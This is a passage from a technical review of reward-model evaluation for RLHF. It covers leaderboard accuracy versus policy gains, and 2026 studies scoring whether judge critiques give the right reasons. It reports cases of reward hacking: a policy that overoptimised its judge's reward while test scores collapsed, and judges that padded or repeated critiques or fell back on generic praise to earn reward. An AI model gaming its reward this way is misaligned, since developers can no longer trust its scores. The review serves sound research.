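The closest thing to a 2026 replication is *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, which used 13 public reward models to train four small policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, with RLOO and three runs per combination. The reward models ranged from 30.6 to 84.1 on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, so a narrow range of quality can't explain a weak result. The correlation between accuracy on the policy's own training prompts and improvement never exceeded 0.4. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 prompts correlated negatively with improvement, as the previous section described. For that test, the team relabelled the benchmark with the reward model that served as the ground truth, so the negative correlation does not apply directly to published leaderboard scores.

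The study offers an explanation for why accuracy predicts so little in training. Suppose a policy gives a mediocre answer with a true reward of 0.8 half the time, an excellent answer with a true reward of 1 5% of the time, and otherwise answers with a true reward of −1. Training on the true reward first makes the mediocre answer more common, because the policy writes it so often, and progress then stalls. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 is less accurate, but it speeds up training because it moves the policy straight toward the excellent answer.

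The same error would do harm in best-of-16 selection. If each answer has a 5% chance of being excellent, there is a 44% chance that none of the 16 is. The mediocre answer is then the best available, and this reward model doesn't separate it from the bad ones. So one reward model can be worse than another for selection but better for training, even with the same policy and prompt.

The team used this idea to design a modified accuracy, which does not count a wrong ranking as a mistake if the worse answer scores below the policy's average for that prompt. Training will usually make such an answer less likely. For example, if the policy's answers average 0.5, a reward model can give the better answer 0.2 and the worse one 0.3 without being marked wrong. This measure usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlations also stayed below 0.4.

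These runs were short, with two passes over the prompts and a low learning rate, so they mostly show how quickly each reward model improved the policy. Malik and colleagues took the best checkpoint of each run, which comes closer to measuring how good the policy could get. A reward model might do well on one measure and poorly on the other. *R-Align* (2026) also reports weak correlations for generative reward models, with label accuracy and RLHF results correlating at 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark.

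### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how far the policy moves away from the answers the reward model was good at judging. Best-of-16 leaves the policy unchanged, so the reward model does almost the same job as in a benchmark. In PPO, the reward model repeatedly scores new outputs from a policy that is being trained to raise those scores. DPO as Frick and colleagues used it falls in between, because it changes the policy, but the reward model had scored all the answers before training began, so training could not search for new outputs that it scores too highly. This may be why accuracy predicted their results fairly well, and why InternLM2-7B-Reward could succeed despite its different lineage. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may require other qualities in a reward model. In simulations by Wen and colleagues, accuracy also predicted best-of-N results better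 than PPO results, though the difference was smaller.

The number of reward models also limits what each study can show. A correlation of 0.87 across 113 models has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.82 to 0.91, if we treat the models as independent. With only nine models, a correlation of 0.77 could reflect a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95. The PPE result is therefore compatible with a relationship as strong as the one for best-of-N, or with a weak one like those found in 2026.

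A narrow range of scores weakens correlations further. The nine reward models in the PPE experiment differed by only ten points in accuracy, and seven of them were within six points of each other. Including very bad reward models raises the correlation, as it did in the PPO experiment with 17 reward models, but that doesn't help someone choose between the top few entries on a leaderboard.

Finally, the studies define a better output in different ways. Most of the tests in the RewardBench 2 experiments have definite right answers, while voters on Chatbot Arena also respond to tone, length and layout. Even automatic tests can conflict, so whether a reward model worked can depend on which test the developer cares about. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model more than doubled the policy's AlpacaEval score, but lowered its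 Arena-Hard score from 42.3 to 39.8 and its score on FoFo, a test of following formats, from 37.0 to 32.4.

### What a leaderboard gap is worth

For best-of-N, a large gap on a leaderboard is good evidence that the higher-scoring model will pick better answers, particularly if the gap is in the domain the developer needs. A lead of a few points is weak evidence, since even a seven-point lead in overall score sometimes went with worse picks in the table of 17 reward models. The developer can also test the leading candidates directly by generating one set of answers and having each reward model choose from it. This needs no training and takes little effort compared with the harm a wrong choice could do.

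When a reward model labels pairs for DPO, its accuracy on individual human votes is the best guide so far, if the aim is to please people like those voters. The benchmark prompts should resemble the ones the policy will face, and a clear weakness in one area is a reason for caution even if the average is high. The evidence comes from only nine reward models and one policy, so a lead of one or two points should not decide which reward model to use.

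For PPO and similar algorithms, a leaderboard is mainly useful for ruling out bad reward models. Among competent ones, the available experiments give no good reason to expect the higher scorer to produce the better policy. A reward model trained from the developer's own base model, on prompts like those used to train the policy, is a safer choice than an unrelated one that scores ten points higher. Higher scores stopped helping at around 50 on RewardBench 2, but that threshold comes from one 8-billion-parameter policy and one set of tests. A stronger policy may need a better reward model before its performance levels off, so short trial runs with two or three candidates remain more reliable than benchmark scores.

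## Correct verdicts with wrong reasons: comparing critiques with reference reasons

The experiments so far used only a reward model's score or verdict. A generative reward model also writes a critique, and in 2026 three teams tested whether the critique is sound when the verdict is right. Wang and colleagues published *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* in January, and *R-Align* and *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* followed in February. Each team compared critiques with reference reasons, which are independent accounts of why one answer is better than the other.

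### HelpSteer3

All three studies draw on HelpSteer3, a dataset Nvidia released in 2025 that records people's reasons as well as their preferences. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons, each with a prompt from a real chatbot conversation and answers from two language models. The prompts cover general questions (46%), programming (22%), languages other than English (20%), and science and mathematics (12%).

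Between three and five annotators judged each pair independently. They picked the better answer, rated it slightly better, better or much better, and justified the choice in one or two sentences. They also explained at greater length how helpful each answer was. They could look up facts online but could not use language models. More than 6,400 people took part. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions and work experience in software for code.

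To reduce noise, the Nvidia team kept the three annotations of each pair that agreed best, and dropped the pair if even these were far apart. The remaining annotations agree closely on the verdict, with a weighted kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), though some of this agreement is due to the filter. The filter also doesn't take the written comments into account, so three annotators who prefer the same answer can each have a different reason.

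People also sometimes give reasons that are not about content. In a keyword count in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, about half of the short justifications contained a word related to correctness, about half contained one related to clarity or layout, and 31% contained one about length or detail. Mentioning formatting therefore makes a critique wrong only if formatting did not decide the pair in question.

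### Spurious correctness and fidelity

*R-Align* first used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to merge the three annotators' comments on each pair into one reference explanation. Gemini was instructed to treat the annotators' findings as true and, where they conflicted, to give objective errors more weight than matters of taste. The reward model under test then wrote its own critique and verdict. Finally, Gemini listed the decisive factors in the reference, checked whether the critique explicitly named them, and passed or failed the critique. A critique failed if it was too vague, invented a fault or missed the main one.

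In one example, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. Answer A sympathises and gives advice in a bulleted list. Answer B explains the role of the amygdala and recommends more practice. The reward model picks A because the list is easy to scan. The reference verdict is also A, but the reference reason is that A is kind and B is clinical, so the critique fails.

Spurious correctness is the share of correct verdicts whose critique fails this check. The fidelity score is the share of all pairs on which the verdict is correct and the critique passes. It follows that

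$$\text{fidelity} = \text{label accuracy} \times (1 - \text{spurious correctness}).$$

Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, has a label accuracy of 74.1% on HelpSteer3 and a spurious correctness of 40.0%. Its fidelity score is 0.741 × 0.600, or 44.5%. Of 1,000 pairs, it would judge 741 correctly, 445 of them for the right reasons and 296 for the wrong ones.

| Model, tested on HelpSteer3 | Label accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity |
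|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1 | 5.6 | 73.7 |
| GPT-5, thinking | 76.0 | 11.7 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4 | 12.4 | 68.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 79.9 | 12.5 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, chat | 75.9 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-32B | 75.1 | 32.9 | 50.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.5 | 37.9 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 40.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 72.8 | 44.8 | 40.2 |
| RM-R1-DS-32B | 73.2 | 50.7 | 36.1 |
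| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 59.0 | 30.6 |

The label accuracies differ by at most about seven points, while spurious correctness ranges from 5.6% to 59.0%. RRM-32B, which its developers trained specifically to judge answers, has the worst result. It is slightly more accurate than Qwen3-14B, but most of its correct verdicts fail the check.

Those verdicts are unlikely to be luck. A judge that guesses whenever it lacks the right reason should be correct on half of the remaining pairs. Qwen3-14B comes close to this. It was right for the right reasons on 445 pairs in 1,000, and it chose the labelled answer on 53% of the other 555. RRM-32B did so on 64% of its remaining 694 pairs. Either the references leave out some valid reasons that RRM-32B gives, or its verdicts depend on features that predict the label but are absent from its critiques. Length and layout are obvious candidates, and they would stop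 predicting the label once a policy learned to exploit them.

### Two policies

To test whether this matters in training, *R-Align* used each judge to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B, with PPO. The policy answered prompts from Chatbot Arena, and the judge compared each answer with a reference answer that a different model had written in advance. The reward was +1 if the judge preferred the policy's answer and −1 if it didn't, with a rule against answers much longer than the reference.

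The two judges' label accuracies differ by less than a point on the three benchmarks the team used. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, and the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests in mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and conversation. The policy trained with RRM-32B clearly overoptimised its reward, which was still rising when the policy's performance on the same tests collapsed.

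The policy received only the +1 or −1, so the judge's poor reasons could not have affected its training directly. The team proposes that they may have been a symptom of a judge that chose on superficial grounds, in which case PPO would have trained the policy to produce whatever the judge rewarded.

Lineage is another possible explanation. Qwen3-14B is from the same family as the policy, whereas RRM-32B is based on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an earlier-generation model. A difference in lineage between the reward model and the policy also coincided with poor results in the RewardBench 2 PPO experiments. Finding a judge outside the Qwen3 family with low spurious correctness would help separate the two explanations.

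### The correlation of 0.95

The team then compared benchmark scores with policy results for all the reward models it had used in training. This comparison produced the weak correlations for label accuracy reported in the previous section. Fidelity correlated much more strongly with policy results, at 0.95 on HelpSteer3 (against 0.37 for label accuracy), 0.92 on RewardBench 2 and 0.96 on PPE. If this pattern held generally, fidelity would give developers a much better way to choose a reward model than any leaderboard.

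Only seven reward models produced these numbers. One is RRM-32B. Two are Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B as Alibaba released them, and the other four are versions of these that the team trained itself, two of them with a reward for matching reference reasons. The published averages for six of the policies make it possible to recalculate the correlations without some of the models:

| Reward models included | Number | Label accuracy and policy score | Fidelity and policy score |
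|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| Without RRM-32B | 6 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Without RRM-32B and the two trained on reference reasons | 4 | 0.92 | 0.42 |

RRM-32B accounts for nearly all of the contrast between fidelity and label accuracy on HelpSteer3. Its label accuracy is in the middle of the group, but its fidelity is by far the lowest, and it produced the worst policy. Without it, fidelity predicts the results only slightly better than label accuracy, at 0.90 against 0.81, and six models are far too few to distinguish those values. Fidelity keeps a larger lead without RRM-32B on the other two benchmarks, RewardBench 2 (0.81 against 0.66) and PPE (0.92 against 0.65).

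The last row of the table shows how much the other rows depend on the team's own method. The correlation reverses when three models are removed, so it is fragile, and four points are too few to show which measure is better. The two models trained on reference reasons produced the best policies at their sizes, which is consistent with fidelity helping. But their training may also have improved other things, such as how accurate their verdicts are on unfamiliar answers.

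It is also unclear how large the collapse was. The published correlations imply that the RRM-32B policy averaged about 54.8, compared with 53.9 before training and 57.6 to 61.7 for the other six policies. Either the collapse mostly cancelled an earlier gain, or the score comes from a checkpoint before the lowest point.

### Checklists of atomic reasons

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, from the Qwen team at Alibaba, measures how many of the human annotators' reasons a model finds, which gives a partly correct critique credit that a pass-or-fail grade would not. The team sampled pairs from four domains of HelpSteer3 and had GPT-5 split the annotators' comments on each pair into atomic reasons, short statements that each describe one specific fault. GPT-5 had to remove duplicates, vague remarks and points on which the annotators contradicted each other, and could not add points of its own.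 The benchmark has 1,000 pairs with three to seven reasons each, averaging 4.37. The team checked 93 of the lists by hand and found them faithful to the comments.

The model under test lists its own reasons in order of importance and gives a verdict. The list has a fixed length, such as five, so that a model can't succeed by naming every possible fault. Another language model then compares the two lists and scores each match from 0 (absent, contradicted or too vague) to 1 (fully stated). Each reason can count only once, which stops a broad statement from matching several specific ones. If $s_{ij}$ is the score for matching human reason $i$ with model reason $j$, and $\pi$ is a set of one-to-one matches, the result for a pair with $n$ human reasons is

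$$\frac{1}{n}\max_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}s_{ij}.$$

Averaged over all pairs, this is the model's rationale consistency.

In one pair, a user asks for advertisements for "Tips" that say playing your game in advance relieves stress, with a limit of 100 characters. The four points on the human checklist are that answer A never mentions the name "Tips", uses hashtags and exceeds 100 characters, and that answer B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. The annotators, OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini all chose B. The critique from o3 covered every point except the hashtags and scored 3/4. The critique from o3-mini praised B's emoji, its clear labels and its heading stating fewer than 100 characters. It did not count the characters or mention the missing name, and scored 0/4.

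Across the 19 models the team tested, accuracy and rationale consistency generally rose together. However, o3-mini had only about half of o3's rationale consistency despite similar accuracy, and Gemini 3 Flash matched Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy but fell well short of its rationale consistency. The best models scored only around 0.4 on rationale consistency.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* calls the o3-mini pattern "deceptive alignment", which is misleading. In AI safety, the term normally refers to a model that behaves well during training so that it can pursue different aims later. The study uses it for a judge that reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons. It doesn't test for strategy or intent, and a judge that had learned to favor tidy formatting would produce the same results.

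Two checks support the measure. Rationale consistency barely changed when DeepSeek-R1 replaced Alibaba's Qwen3 as the matcher, and the two sets of scores shared 98% of their variation. This agreement between two language models does not show that people would match the reasons in the same way. In the second check, the ranking of models was similar (a rank correlation of 0.85) on 207 creative-writing pairs from a different group of annotators. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose to first place on these pairs, so the ability to find the right reasons depends partly on the subject.

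### Judging compared with mathematics

Wang and colleagues, from another team at Alibaba, wanted to know whether models are especially likely to reach correct results with flawed reasoning when they judge. They compared judgements of HelpSteer3 pairs with solutions to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked each model's mathematics solutions against known ones and its critiques against the human comments.

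In mathematics, correct answers almost never came with invalid reasoning. In judging, 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with flawed critiques, as did 33.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44.2% of those from a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 model. This difference is to be expected, because a judge choosing between two options can pick the right one by chance.

The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because some of the mismatch in judging may come from a stricter standard. A checker can accept a valid derivation that doesn't resemble the known solution, whereas a critique that makes a sound point no annotator mentioned is more likely to count as flawed.

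Incorrect verdicts, however, almost always came with flawed critiques. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that a wrong verdict reliably signals a bad critique. The result also follows largely from the method, because the human comments support the labelled answer and a critique that favours the other answer can hardly agree with them. Where the label is questionable, a reasonable critique that disagrees with it would also be judged flawed.

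The team also tested several ways of checking a critique, using 49 critiques that people had labelled as sound or flawed. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the critiques without seeing the human comments, it agreed with the labels on 36 of them. When it extracted the core arguments from the critique and the human comments and compared them, it agreed on 45. GPT-5 mini improved from 24 to 42. With so few critiques, the exact percentages are uncertain, but improvements of this size are unlikely to be chance. The results suggest that a model needs reference reasons to judge reliably whether another model's reasons are sound.

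The team made that comparison with the F1 score, which combines recall (the share of the annotators' points that the critique covers) with precision (the share of the critique's points that match one of the annotators'). Suppose the annotators list two core points and the critique makes four, one of which matches. Recall is 1/2, precision is 1/4, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 1/3. The version the team used for training requires an F1 above 0.5, so this critique fails. Listing extra points improves recall but usually lowers precision.

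### Why the levels differ

The strongest models look very different under the three methods. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reaches a correct verdict on HelpSteer3, its critique fails 12.4% of the time in one study and 26.1% in another. Gemini 3 Pro has a spurious correctness of only 5.6%, but no model recovers much more than 40% of the atomic reasons.

These numbers can all be accurate because they measure different things. A critique that finds the decisive fault but misses three minor ones on a checklist of four passes the *R-Align* check, which covers only the decisive factors, but scores 0.25 on rationale consistency. If the critique also makes several points that the annotators did not, that lowers its F1 score. Rationale consistency also covers pairs on which the model gave the wrong verdict, so a score of 0.4 does not mean that 60% of correct verdicts are spurious.

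Even a careful judge could not expect to score 1.0. A model limited to five reasons can recover at most five items from a seven-item checklist. Each checklist also combines the observations of three people, and one person working alone would probably miss some of them. Scoring each annotator against the others would show how much of the gap is ordinary human disagreement. The checklists contain only faults, so a critique gets no credit for correctly explaining what the better answer does well.

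Valid reasons can be left out of the checklist before any critique is compared with it. In one HelpSteer3 conversation, a user claims that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted that Margaret Thatcher had hypnotised him. One answer suggests that the user means Geoffrey Howe, who may have called himself "mesmerized". An annotator noted that Hurd's first name was Douglas, but GPT-5 left this out of the checklist as extraneous. When GPT-5 later took the test, its own critique also mentioned Douglas Hurd. It got full marks because it also made the three points on the checklist, but a critique that relied only on Hurd's identity would have scored zero.

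*R-Align* acknowledges that several lines of reasoning can support the same verdict, and argues that the problem is small in practice because strong models mostly agree with the references. But the references also come from a strong model, and similar models may agree partly because they share habits of judgement, not only because the reasons are objective.

### Gemini as author, judge and winner

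Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references for *R-Align*, judged whether critiques matched them, and had the lowest spurious correctness on all three benchmarks. For HelpSteer3, it merged human comments into the references, which limited what it could write. RewardBench 2 and PPE have no such comments, so Gemini was given the label and had to explain why it was right, which meant inventing a justification if the label was a mistake or a voter's whim.

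On PPE, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the human voters on only 62.7% of pairs, fewer than most of the other models, but its spurious correctness was just 1.6%. The voters never said why they preferred an answer, so the 1.6% reflects how often Gemini's critiques agree with Gemini's own guesses about their reasons.

Self-preference can't explain all of these results, though. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in their thinking modes also did well, with 3.4% and 5.1% on RewardBench 2, and neither is a Google model. The ranking of strong models above small ones is therefore more believable than Gemini's exact figure.

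The human check on Gemini's judging is limited. People compared 53 of Qwen3-14B's critiques with the references, and Gemini's decisions matched theirs with an F1 score of 0.90. If about 60% of those critiques were sound, as Qwen3-14B's overall results suggest, a judge that passed every one would score 0.75. The check also tested only how well Gemini matched critiques to references, not whether the references were correct. A similar concern applies to the study by Wang and colleagues, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro helped to judge its own critiques.

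Later work has tried to improve both the scoring and the references. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes points that a critique omits from points that it gets wrong. With $m$ points correct, $u$ missing and $e$ misstated, the score is $2m/(2m+u+2e)$. A critique that covers three of five points correctly scores 0.75 if it omits the other two, and 0.6 if it misstates them. Penalizing misstatements more than omissions seems right for a critique that someone will act on, but the score still does not penalize a false claim about something outside the reference list.

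*Judging the Justification* (October 2026) drops reference explanations altogether, because a critique can be valid but differ from the reference, or resemble it but rest on false claims. It instead checks critiques for soundness, coverage and decision support. Soundness is whether the critique's claims are supported by the answers and follow from one another, with each conclusion only as strong as its weakest premise. Coverage is whether the critique addresses the important differences between the answers. Decision support is whether the established points would still justify the verdict if everything the critique left open counted against that verdict.

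Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.5, clarity 0.3 and tone 0.2. A critique shows that A is clearly more accurate than B but does not compare them on clarity or tone. In the worst case for A, B is better on both, and the balance is 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0, so the critique has not justified a verdict for A. If it also shows that the two are equally clear, the worst case becomes 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and the verdict is justified.

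This method can recognise a valid reason that no annotator thought of, but it still partly depends on a reference. To measure coverage, a language model first lists the issues that matter, without seeing the critique. If a judge finds a real fault that isn't on the list, it gets no coverage credit for it, just as with a human checklist.

### Capability and equal accuracy

Despite these weaknesses, two findings appear across the studies. The first is that more capable models tend to give better reasons. Among the 16 models in *R-Align* that the team did not train itself, those that pick the better answer more often usually give better reasons. Calculated from the published scores, the correlation between label accuracy and spurious correctness is −0.79 on HelpSteer3, −0.72 on RewardBench 2 and −0.46 on PPE. The 19 models in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* show the same general trend with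 a different set of references. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the trend suggests that current ones would do better.

Reasoning at length before answering also seems to help, but less reliably than *R-Align* suggests. The thinking versions of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-4B all had lower spurious correctness than their ordinary versions. But the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3.2 had higher spurious correctness than the chat version on all three benchmarks, including 29.5% against 24.9% on HelpSteer3.

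The second finding is that models with the same accuracy can differ widely in the quality of their reasons. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B differ in this way, as do o3-mini and o3. GPT-5 in thinking mode and gpt-oss-120b both score about 76% on HelpSteer3, but when their verdicts are correct, roughly one critique in nine fails for GPT-5 and more than one in three for gpt-oss-120b. The references are unlikely to explain differences this large, since they were the same for every model. *RightDiff* (2026) already cites the work of two of the three teams for the general point that accurate verdicts do not guarantee faithful evaluation.

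## Training experiments: what happens when critiques are added or rewarded

Training experiments are a better test of whether good reasons lead to good verdicts than comparisons between finished models. Researchers can change one thing, such as whether a model writes a critique or is rewarded for a sound one, and keep the rest of the training the same. Comparing finished models can't show whether good reasons led to the good verdicts, because a more capable model tends to be better at both.

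### Does a critique make the verdict more accurate?

In an early test with scalar reward models, *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues, 2024), a language model wrote a short critique of each answer, which was attached to the answer before the reward model scored it. The researchers trained the reward models on 5,000 human comparisons, using six language models to write the critiques and three starting models for the reward models. For comparison, they also trained each starting model without critiques.

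Critiques by GPT-4 Turbo raised the average RewardBench score by about 16 points for a reward model built from Llama 2 7B, and by 14 for one built from a 35-billion-parameter Cohere base model. On reasoning items, the Llama-based model scored 54.5% without critiques, 75.0% with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques, and 43.1% with critiques by a weaker model, Llama 2 7B Chat.

The results were worse for Command R, a Cohere model that had probably already been trained on a lot of preference data. Critiques from all six writers lowered its accuracy on four of the five test sets. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised its accuracy from 73.9% to 82.5% on RewardBench's Chat Hard items, but lowered it from 63.4% to 51.3% on PandaLM, a test with human labels.

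The large gains also started from low scores. Without critiques, the Llama-based model got only 20% of the easy Chat items right, far worse than guessing, so some of the improvement may only make up for poor training. Ye and colleagues estimate that a pair with strong critiques is worth about 40 without, because training on 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques worked better than training on 200,000 pairs without critiques. But GPT-4 Turbo also wrote a critique of every test answer, so its judgement contributed to the result. When the critiques came from Command R+, a weaker critic, the advantage had nearly disappeared at 200,000 pairs.

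Command R+ also graded answers directly from 0 to 10, with and without writing a critique first. Writing a critique raised its accuracy on reasoning items from 6.7% to 36.9%. Both figures are below chance, most likely because the better answer had to get a strictly higher grade and the model often gave both answers the same one. The critique may therefore have helped mainly by breaking ties.

*Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) trained reward models to write their own critiques before scoring. Each model first learned to imitate critiques by a larger model. The team then trained its scoring layer on critiques it had written itself, so that the training critiques would resemble those at test time. Accuracy on RewardBench was higher than that of ordinary scalar models by 4.65 percentage points with 8 billion parameters and by 5.84 with 70 billion. This is better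 evidence that writing a critique helps, since no outside model supplies a critique at test time.

Developers then turned to reinforcement learning. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), DeepSeek described DeepSeek-GRM, which writes principles for each question, critiques the answers against them and grades each answer. Its training reward depends only on whether the grades favour the right answer. Sampling 32 critiques, filtering out the poor ones with a second model and combining the remaining grades raised its average benchmark score from about 70 to about 73. *RM-R1* (2025) trained judges to write their own criteria for chat questions and to solve reasoning questions themselves before judging. The judges first learned to imitate the reasoning of stronger models, and were then rewarded only for picking the right answer.

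Wang and colleagues tested RM-R1 on seven benchmarks. The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 70.4%, up from 66.7% for the model it was trained from, and the 7-billion-parameter version averaged 57.6%, up from 52.1%. The starting models also write out their reasoning before they answer, so these gains come from the training, not from adding a critique.

Three scalar models with about 8 billion parameters scored between 65.7% and 68.7% on the same benchmarks, well above the small RM-R1. A scalar model with 70 billion parameters reached 71.8%, slightly more than the large RM-R1. These models differ in base model and data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of writing critiques, but it shows that a small judge that writes them can be much less accurate than a scalar model of similar size.

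### Ways to reward the reasons

The judges above learned from verdicts alone. In 2026 several teams added a reward for the critique, using the kinds of reference reasons that the previous section described. They combined it with the reward for the verdict in different ways:

| Method | Wrong verdict | Correct verdict, critique misses the reasons | Correct verdict, critique matches fully |
|---|---|---|---|
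| Outcome-only training | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *R-Align* | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wang and colleagues | 0 | 1 | 1 + λ |
| Li and colleagues | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

The weight λ is between 0 and 1. None of the methods rewards a good critique that ends in the wrong verdict. Wang and colleagues tried rewarding such critiques, and average accuracy fell.

In *R-Align*, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations for the training pairs, and the open model gpt-oss-120b decided whether each critique matched its reference. The judge being trained gets no reward unless its verdict is correct and its critique matches. This is strict, because a judge that picks the right answer for a valid reason not in the reference gets no reward, the same as one that picks the wrong answer.

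*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* gives partial credit. The judge lists its reasons in order of importance, and a checker matches them with the human ones. The reward for the list is its average precision, a measure from search engine research:

$$R_{\text{reasons}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} P(k)\,\mathbb{I}(k).$$

Here $n$ is the number of human reasons, $\mathbb{I}(k)$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and $P(k)$ is the share of the first $k$ reasons that match. Suppose there are three human reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match. The reward is (1 + 2/3)/3, or 0.56. If its third and fourth reasons match instead, the reward is (1/3 + 2/4)/3, or 0.28. Training multiplies this reward by 1 if the verdict is correct and by 0 if it is wrong. The reward is therefore higher when the important reasons come first, but the formula does not penalize padding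 at the end of the list.

When Wang and colleagues rewarded a judge for recall, the share of human points that its critique covers, it wrote more and more points. Its reward rose while its benchmark accuracy fell. They switched to the F1 score, which also counts precision, but in long runs the judge learned to repeat the same critique. They then told the checker to look for repetition before scoring.

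Their other problem was that few preference datasets include human critiques. They tried rewarding critiques where they had human references and only verdicts elsewhere, but this gave worse results than rewarding only verdicts on all the data. They therefore trained a second reward model, MetaRM, on the pairs with human critiques to predict the combined reward from the question, the answers and the critique. They then used it to score critiques of the remaining pairs. They kept updating MetaRM during training because its accuracy declined as the judge's critiques changed.

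### More accurate verdicts, worse reasons

*R-Align* trained two Qwen3 models both ways on the same data. Each cell gives label accuracy, then fidelity, which counts a verdict only if it is correct and has a matching critique.

| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 72.9 / 39.5 | 82.7 / 62.4 | 62.2 / 34.1 |
| 8B, outcome-only | 72.9 / 40.4 | 89.2 / 66.1 | 63.7 / 33.5 |
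| 8B, R-Align | 73.1 / 47.8 | 89.8 / 70.3 | 63.6 / 41.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 74.1 / 44.5 | 87.9 / 70.2 | 65.2 / 41.1 |
| 14B, outcome-only | 75.5 / 40.1 | 88.1 / 62.5 | 65.7 / 35.6 |
| 14B, R-Align | 76.3 / 54.0 | 92.0 / 78.5 | 65.7 / 48.1 |

On HelpSteer3, outcome-only training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5% but lowered its fidelity, the share of verdicts with the right reasons, from 44.5% to 40.1%. Fidelity fell on all three benchmarks for this model, but rose on two of them for the 8-billion-parameter model.

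Rewarding the reasons improved fidelity everywhere. Some of that improvement was expected, because Gemini wrote the references for both training and testing, and the judges may have learned what Gemini tends to mention. Verdicts improved less consistently. On RewardBench 2, the 14B judge scored almost four points higher than with outcome-only training, but neither judge improved on the human votes in PPE.

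*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* gives a more detailed account of how critiques decline. It measures rationale consistency, the share of human reasons that a judge recovers. Outcome-only training on HelpSteer3 lowered this share from 0.25 to 0.21, while rewarding the reasons as well raised it to 0.37. On creative writing, which the judges had not trained on, outcome-only training lowered it from 0.24 to 0.17, and the combined reward raised it only to 0.25. Much of what the judge learned about giving reasons therefore didn't carry over to a new subject.

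DeepSeek-R1 also labelled faults in the critiques. Before training, 18% of the stated reasons praised one answer without comparing it to the other. The share rose to 62% after outcome-only training but was close to zero with the combined reward. The outcome-only judge also made more claims that a reader could not check, and more often commented only on style. It had apparently stopped looking for specific errors because general praise earned the same reward.

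The two judges earned almost identical rewards for their verdicts during training, but performed differently on unfamiliar benchmarks. With Qwen3-14B, rewarding reasons raised accuracy from 83.6% to 86.7% on RM-Bench and from 70.0% to 79.1% on JudgeBench. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the gains were 2.2 and 6.3 points. This supports the idea that learning to look for actual faults helps a judge with new material.

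Wang and colleagues report a smaller benefit. Their 7-billion-parameter judge did better on all seven benchmarks when they rewarded critiques. The published averages are 64.8% with the critique reward and 61.6% without it, but the seven individual scores with the reward average 63.4%, so the gain is 1.9 points rather than 3.2. The judge's critiques also became more varied, with 4,436 different verbs and adjectives compared with 1,633. Words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" became more common, while "comprehensive" and "clear" became less common.

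### Do the trained policies improve?

*R-Align* used each of its six judges to train a Qwen3-8B policy. The untrained policy averaged 53.9 over eight tests, and the trained ones scored as follows:

| How the judge was trained | Policy average, 8B judge | Policy average, 14B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Not trained to judge | 58.1 | 59.1 |
| Outcome-only | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| R-Align | 59.7 | 61.7 |

Training the judge only on outcomes raised its label accuracy on nearly every benchmark, but policies trained with that judge were no better than those trained with the original Qwen3 models. Rewarding the judge's reasons added about two points.

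The gains were largest in open-ended conversation. With the 8B judges, the policy scored 59.5 on Arena-Hard v2 with R-Align and 53.1 with outcome-only training. On the coding test LiveCodeBench, the scores were 51.5 and 47.4. However, the R-Align policy scored 26.9 on IFBench, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, compared with 30.3 for the outcome-only policy and 32.0 before any training. The published results include no error bars, and a two-point difference could partly reflect variation between runs, though R-Align came out ahead at both sizes.

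The policy experiment in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* also used Arena-Hard v2. On creative writing, the policy scored 69.1 with the combined reward and 62.0 with the outcome-only judge, a gap well outside the confidence intervals. On hard prompts, the scores were 21.2 and 19.1, with overlapping intervals.

Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps with each kind of judge and compared the two policies directly. The policy trained with the critique-rewarded judge won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%, averaged over four evaluator models from different developers. All four favoured it, by about 5 to 23 percentage points. Its answers were also shorter, so a preference for longer answers doesn't explain the result.

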